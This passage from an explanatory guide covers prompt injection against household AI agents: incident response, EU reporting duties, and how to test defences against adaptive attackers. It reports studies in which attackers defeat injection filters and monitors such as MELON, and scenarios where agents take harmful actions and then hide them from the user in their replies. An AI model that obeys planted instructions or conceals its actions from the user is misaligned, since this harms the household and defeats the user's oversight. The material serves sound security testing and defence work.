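Some products try to keep the user's attention. Atlas has a "watch mode" that is meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looks at another tab. Willison tried it in October 2025 on GitHub and on a bank's website, and the agent carried on both times. Anthropic has moved towards asking users for approval less often. Willison noted that in 2026 it made "auto mode", in which software approves many actions, the default for its programming agent Claude Code on three subscription plans. Users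 may read the remaining requests more carefully, but they also depend more on the software's judgement.

Refusing an action has to prevent the agent from taking it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that an agent may still be able to proceed after a review records a rejection. The owner can test for this by refusing a request to unlock the door and checking that it stays locked. Jarmak also recommends extending an agent's authority one type of action at a time, because a good record with one type is no evidence about another. For example, a year of controlling the heating well doesn't show that the agent can safely operate the lock.

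### After an attack gets through

The owner should have a plan ready in case he discovers that the agent has forwarded a week of his mail to a stranger and paid £90 to a fake firm.

1. **Log.** The software should record each action, its source and a unique number before carrying it out. If the agent crashes during a payment and tries again, the bank can use the number to avoid paying twice. The owner saves a copy of the log before he changes anything.
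2. **Stop.** He pauses the agent with a control that doesn't depend on the agent, then checks whether it has left a window open or a task half finished.
3. **Revoke credentials.** He removes the agent's keys from the lock and windows and cancels its access to his mail and bank. The stolen mail may include password-reset links, so he changes those passwords too.
4. **Reverse.** He works backwards through the log, disputes the payment, restores deleted files and removes any poisoned notes. He can't recall the forwarded mail.
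5. **Patch.** He closes the route the attacker used before he turns the agent back on, because otherwise the same email could work again. If only the vendor can fix the fault, he leaves the affected permission off.
6. **Notify.** He tells the vendor, whose other customers may have the same weakness, and the people whose messages the stranger now has.

The order of the steps is flexible. He should ring the bank as soon as he sees the payment, since the bank may still be able to stop it. Manufacturers can also take a long time over the fifth step. Even the Jeep recall took about two years to reach nearly all the vehicles.

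The agent must not be able to alter or delete the log or the backups. Jarmak describes a database incident in which a single failure could affect both the live data and its backups. A warning in the agent's instructions would not have separated the two. If the household agent can delete the family's photographs, a different account should control the backup.

### Reporting duties in the EU

Manufacturers now have legal deadlines for part of the sixth step. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required them since 11 September 2026 to report attacks on "products with digital elements". According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Act covers hardware and software made available on the EU market. A networked window motor or a robot vacuum would be an example. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives these deadlines:

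| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within a month |

Manufacturers report through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says that open-source software stewards must also report, as far as they are involved in developing such products.

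According to TechTarget, an actively exploited vulnerability is a flaw that someone has used in a real attack. A flaw that only researchers have demonstrated, like most prompt injections found so far, would probably not count. The definition is also harder to apply to a planted email than to a factory password, because the email exploits a weakness that language models share. Severe incidents include those that compromise sensitive data or run malicious code in a product, so if the email made an agent leak private data, the manufacturer might have to report a severe incident instead.

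The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that, under guidance the Commission published in July 2026, a manufacturer's reporting duty continues after it stops supporting a product, but its duty to deal with the product's vulnerabilities ends. For example, a company may have to report an attack on an old camera without having to fix the camera. Companies don't have to search their older products for problems, so one that pays little attention to them may have less to report.

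The Act's full security requirements for products apply from December 2027. Carmakers in many markets must also follow UN Regulation No. 155, which, as Hong notes, requires certified cybersecurity management throughout a vehicle's life. The household's owner doesn't have to file a report under the Act, but his complaint to the manufacturer can start the manufacturer's 24-hour reporting deadline.

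## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

The household's owner may now have a filter on his mail, a model that its developer trained to ignore planted instructions, and a front door that opens only after he approves. Someone still has to attack the agent to find out whether these defences work. The result depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries, because an attacker whose first email fails can send a different one.

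### Setting up a test

Suppose the vendor hires a security company to test the agent. The testers build a copy with an imitation lock, mailbox and bank account, fill the mailbox with a realistic week of mail, and try to make the agent unlock the door.

Testers begin by writing down what the attacker knows and controls. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. At the highest, the attacker can see everything inside it. At the middle level, he can send it text and see the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and at the lowest he sees only its finished answers. A criminal attacking a commercial household agent would normally have the lowest level. But he can buy the same agent and practise at home, so the testers should assume he knows which defences it uses, even though they let him write only one email.

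Testers should judge an attack's success by what the agent does. The attack has worked if the imitation lock opens, even if the agent's reply mentions a suspicious email, and has failed if the agent only writes that it will open the door. Ordinary software can check the lock, whereas a language model that judges transcripts can miss successful attacks, as the one in *INFUSE* did. Automated attackers can also exploit a poor scoring method. In one trial by Nasr and colleagues, an attacking program raised the score by repeating a string many times, which made the target model likely to echo it but revealed little about the defence. The researchers therefore checked their attacks by hand.

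The testers also count how many ordinary jobs the agent finishes, since an agent could block every attack by refusing every request. Then they show the attacker the results and allow more attempts, up to a limit set in advance. They run promising attacks several times because a model can respond differently to the same text.

After any change to the model, its tools or its instructions, testers repeat the test with the old attacks and some new ones. The old attacks show whether an earlier weakness has come back. The new ones are needed because the developer may have fixed only the weaknesses that the old attacks exploited.

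### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Two were meant to stop jailbreaks and the rest to stop prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates for most of them were near zero.

All the attacks repeat the same cycle of proposing text, scoring the result, keeping the most promising attempts and revising them. The four families of attack differ in who or what does the revising. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording would help, but the researchers consider such methods unreliable for text and used them on only one defence. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model learns from rewards, as in RL-Hammer and PISmith. In the search method, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts. In the fourth family, people do the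 revising, and more than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows how the search method did on 80 cases from AgentDojo, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
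| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI's filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor, Google's filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

Spotlighting made almost no difference. Successful searches needed a median of 13 attempts with no defence and 14 with spotlighting. PIGuard did best and raised the median to 46, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The study by He and colleagues had found no such loss with PIGuard, so a buyer can't assume that either result will hold for another agent.

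MELON's protection depends partly on attackers not knowing how it works. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. Against a Llama model with this defence, the search succeeded 76% of the time when given no information about MELON's design. When given the full design, it found text that took effect only in the first run, and succeeded 95% of the time.

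The other five defences did no better. StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried. Against Meta-SecAlign, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the search. The two jailbreak defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, let through 98% and 100% of attacks respectively. The attackers also got past Data Sentinel, which tests whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret key.

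Spotlighting didn't help on Gemini, but it may have helped on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, where the search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence and 47% with spotlighting. Some of the difference could be chance, because the researchers ran only one search per case and think results vary a lot between runs. They expect a larger search budget to defeat GPT-5 Mini too.

The study also left out CaMeL and other designs with a fixed plan. In most of the cases it chose, the attack could not have succeeded against these designs. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on filters, warnings or training alone, but it gives no reason to doubt fixed-plan designs on tasks that suit them.

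### Why fixed attacks mislead

The GPT-5 Mini results also show the problem with fixed tests. The standard attack never worked on this model, with or without a defence. A company that used only this test would have given a perfect score to an agent with no added protection, and could have wrongly credited the score to any filter it had installed.

A developer can test a program that reads handwriting on a sample of letters because future letters will look much like the sample, but an attacker looks for whatever a sample left out. If the designers of a defence trained or adjusted it on the same published attacks used to test it, a good score may show only that it recognises those attacks. Many of the texts that got past the filters in the study looked like ordinary office notes, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also have stopped a lot of harmless mail.

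Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, drops two older prompt-injection tests because recent models score almost perfectly on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 drops another for the same reason.

People still find attacks that the programs miss. In the 29 scenarios that both the competition and the search covered, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, since hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, but the other two did worse than the search. A thorough test therefore needs skilled people as well as a program, and even if both fail, that doesn't prove the agent is secure.

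### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another public competition. The security company Gray Swan ran it with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, including some whose models were targets. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

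In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker controls part of a marketing message. The attacker has to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Other scenarios involve programming, shopping, health care, finance and home automation.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results look much worse when counted by scenario, as participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and Gemini at least once in all 37.

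In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Gemini took the action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. For a household, the 16% figure matters more, because a burglar can enter through an unlocked door even if the agent later tells the user it unlocked it.

In other ways the rules made attacks easier than usual. Participants saw the whole conversation their text would go into, and they knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Gray Swan asked developers to turn off additional filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. But each attacker had only one turn, so they couldn't build up an attack over several messages. Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong,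 since the rates exclude attacks that succeeded without being concealed, and a longer competition might have found better attacks.

The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but none of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, a weaker open model, worked on Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model with attacks developed against a weak one will therefore make it look more secure than it is. The competition also showed how much one skilled person can matter. A single participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

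### Figures for newer models

Developers have since replaced most of these models. Gray Swan planned to repeat the competition every quarter, and OpenAI and Anthropic have used attacks from the 2026 rounds. The table gives the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Who ran the test | Attacks used | Success within 15 attempts |
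|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1,130 from the first quarter | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | The same 1,130 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | The same 1,130 | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, with OpenAI | 1,810 from the first quarter and April | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, with OpenAI | The same 1,810 | 27.0% |

Both developers report progress, and it looks real on these tests. But the tests now use fixed sets of attacks, so the figures don't measure what a person could achieve by revising an attack specifically against Astra or Opus 5.

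OpenAI also tested Astra with its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with that attacker's methods.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an even better result for Anthropic's model, with no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. If attackers could succeed in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still find no successes about one time in 20. The article also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

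### Two hundred attempts at 0.5%

A low success rate for one attempt can become a high one for many. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At the 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is $1-0.995^{200}$, or about 63%. A stranger could make that many attempts in an afternoon by emailing the household.

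However, real attempts aren't independent, and published results show how inaccurate the formula can be. Some of these results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which covers another Gray Swan test, and others come from VentureBeat, a technology news site that analysed the system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Reported |
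|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's test | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, Anthropic's test | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula gives too high a figure every time, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in one scenario out of 20 and never in the other 19. The average rate is 0.5%, as before. After 200 attempts in each scenario, the attacker is almost certain to have succeeded in the weak one but will have failed in the rest, so the average chance of success is about 5%, not the 63% the formula gives.

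The formula can greatly underestimate the risk from an attacker who learns. He may fail 150 times, notice that one wording nearly worked, and succeed with most of his later attempts. He can also practise in private on his own copy of the system. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. So a model that resists 99.5% of attempts might have about a 50% chance of obeying the first email it receives from an attacker who has practised. The chance would probably be lower for a real household, because the attacker's copy wouldn't contain the family's mail and requests.

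Attacks on different households aren't independent either. If 10,000 households with the same agent receive the same email, a 0.5% success rate would mean that about 50 doors open. In practice, the email might open none of them or thousands, because every copy of the model has the same weaknesses.

A vendor should test layers of defence together instead of multiplying their separate failure rates. Some of Anthropic's products check incoming text for planted instructions and separately block dangerous actions, and Anthropic points out that an attack has to defeat both. If each layer independently stopped 90% of attacks, only 1% would get through, but an attacker can revise the text until it passes both. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters as well as single ones.

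### Comparing rates from different tests

Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% come from different tests, so we can't conclude from them that Opus 5 is four times as safe. Both tests used Gray Swan attacks and allowed 15 attempts, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other. OpenAI's set included later attacks. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while Astra ran with its safeguards on. Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

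Opus 5 and Astra can be roughly compared through Sol, which was in both tests. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in one test, and Astra's was about a third of Sol's in the other. This suggests that Opus 5 resists these attacks better than Astra, but it isn't conclusive because Anthropic's test didn't include the April attacks.

The choice of attacks can also bias a comparison against one model. Anthropic warns that its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable with the others, because participants had developed some of the attacks against that model.

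Even one model can have several very different rates. The figures for coding come from VentureBeat.

| Model | Test | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | All attempts in the Gray Swan competition | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Attacks that had already beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | A separate set of very strong attacks | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's run of 1,130 selected attacks | 0.5% |
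| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, against an automated attacker that adapts | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same, with safeguards | 2.09% |

Opus 4.8 was given a harder test than Opus 4.5, so their equal rates of 0.5% don't mean that Anthropic made no progress between the two. The Opus 4.5 rate includes many clumsy attempts by beginners, whereas the Opus 4.8 rate comes only from attacks that worked on a range of models.

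Success rates from a single competition can also mislead. In the competition held by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a filter and 23.8% succeeded against it with the Prompt Guard filter. The people who attacked the protected version were probably more skilled or more persistent, since the filter is very unlikely to have helped them.

### Questions to ask about a claimed rate

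If a vendor tells the owner that its agent "blocks 99.5% of attacks", the owner, or a regulator acting for thousands of owners, should ask how the vendor got that number.

1. Who ran the test, and who chose the attacks? A developer can run an honest test of its own model, but outsiders should be able to repeat it. A regulator could require the raw results and access to the tested version.
2. What did the attackers know, what could they change, and how many attempts did they have?
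3. Did they revise their attacks against this particular defence, and were skilled people among them? If not, the rate covers only attacks that already existed.
4. What counted as a success? The answer should name an action, such as opening the lock, and explain who or what checked that it happened.
5. What are the counts behind the percentage? The vendor should give the rate per attempt, the number of scenarios in which any attack succeeded, and the rate after 10, 100 or more attempts.
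6. Does the test match the way the buyer will use the agent? Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding test but did badly with a graphical interface. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap between attacks typed directly into a chat, which rarely worked, and attacks through tools and outside content, which worked more often.
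7. Which safeguards were on, and will the buyer get the same ones?
8. How much ordinary work did the agent finish with those safeguards on, and how often did they raise a false alarm?
9. What has changed since the test? A new model or an added tool calls for another one, and the vendor should say who will pay for it.
10. What can an attacker do with one success? A 2% rate may be tolerable for an agent that drafts replies and far too high for one that can unlock the front door without asking.
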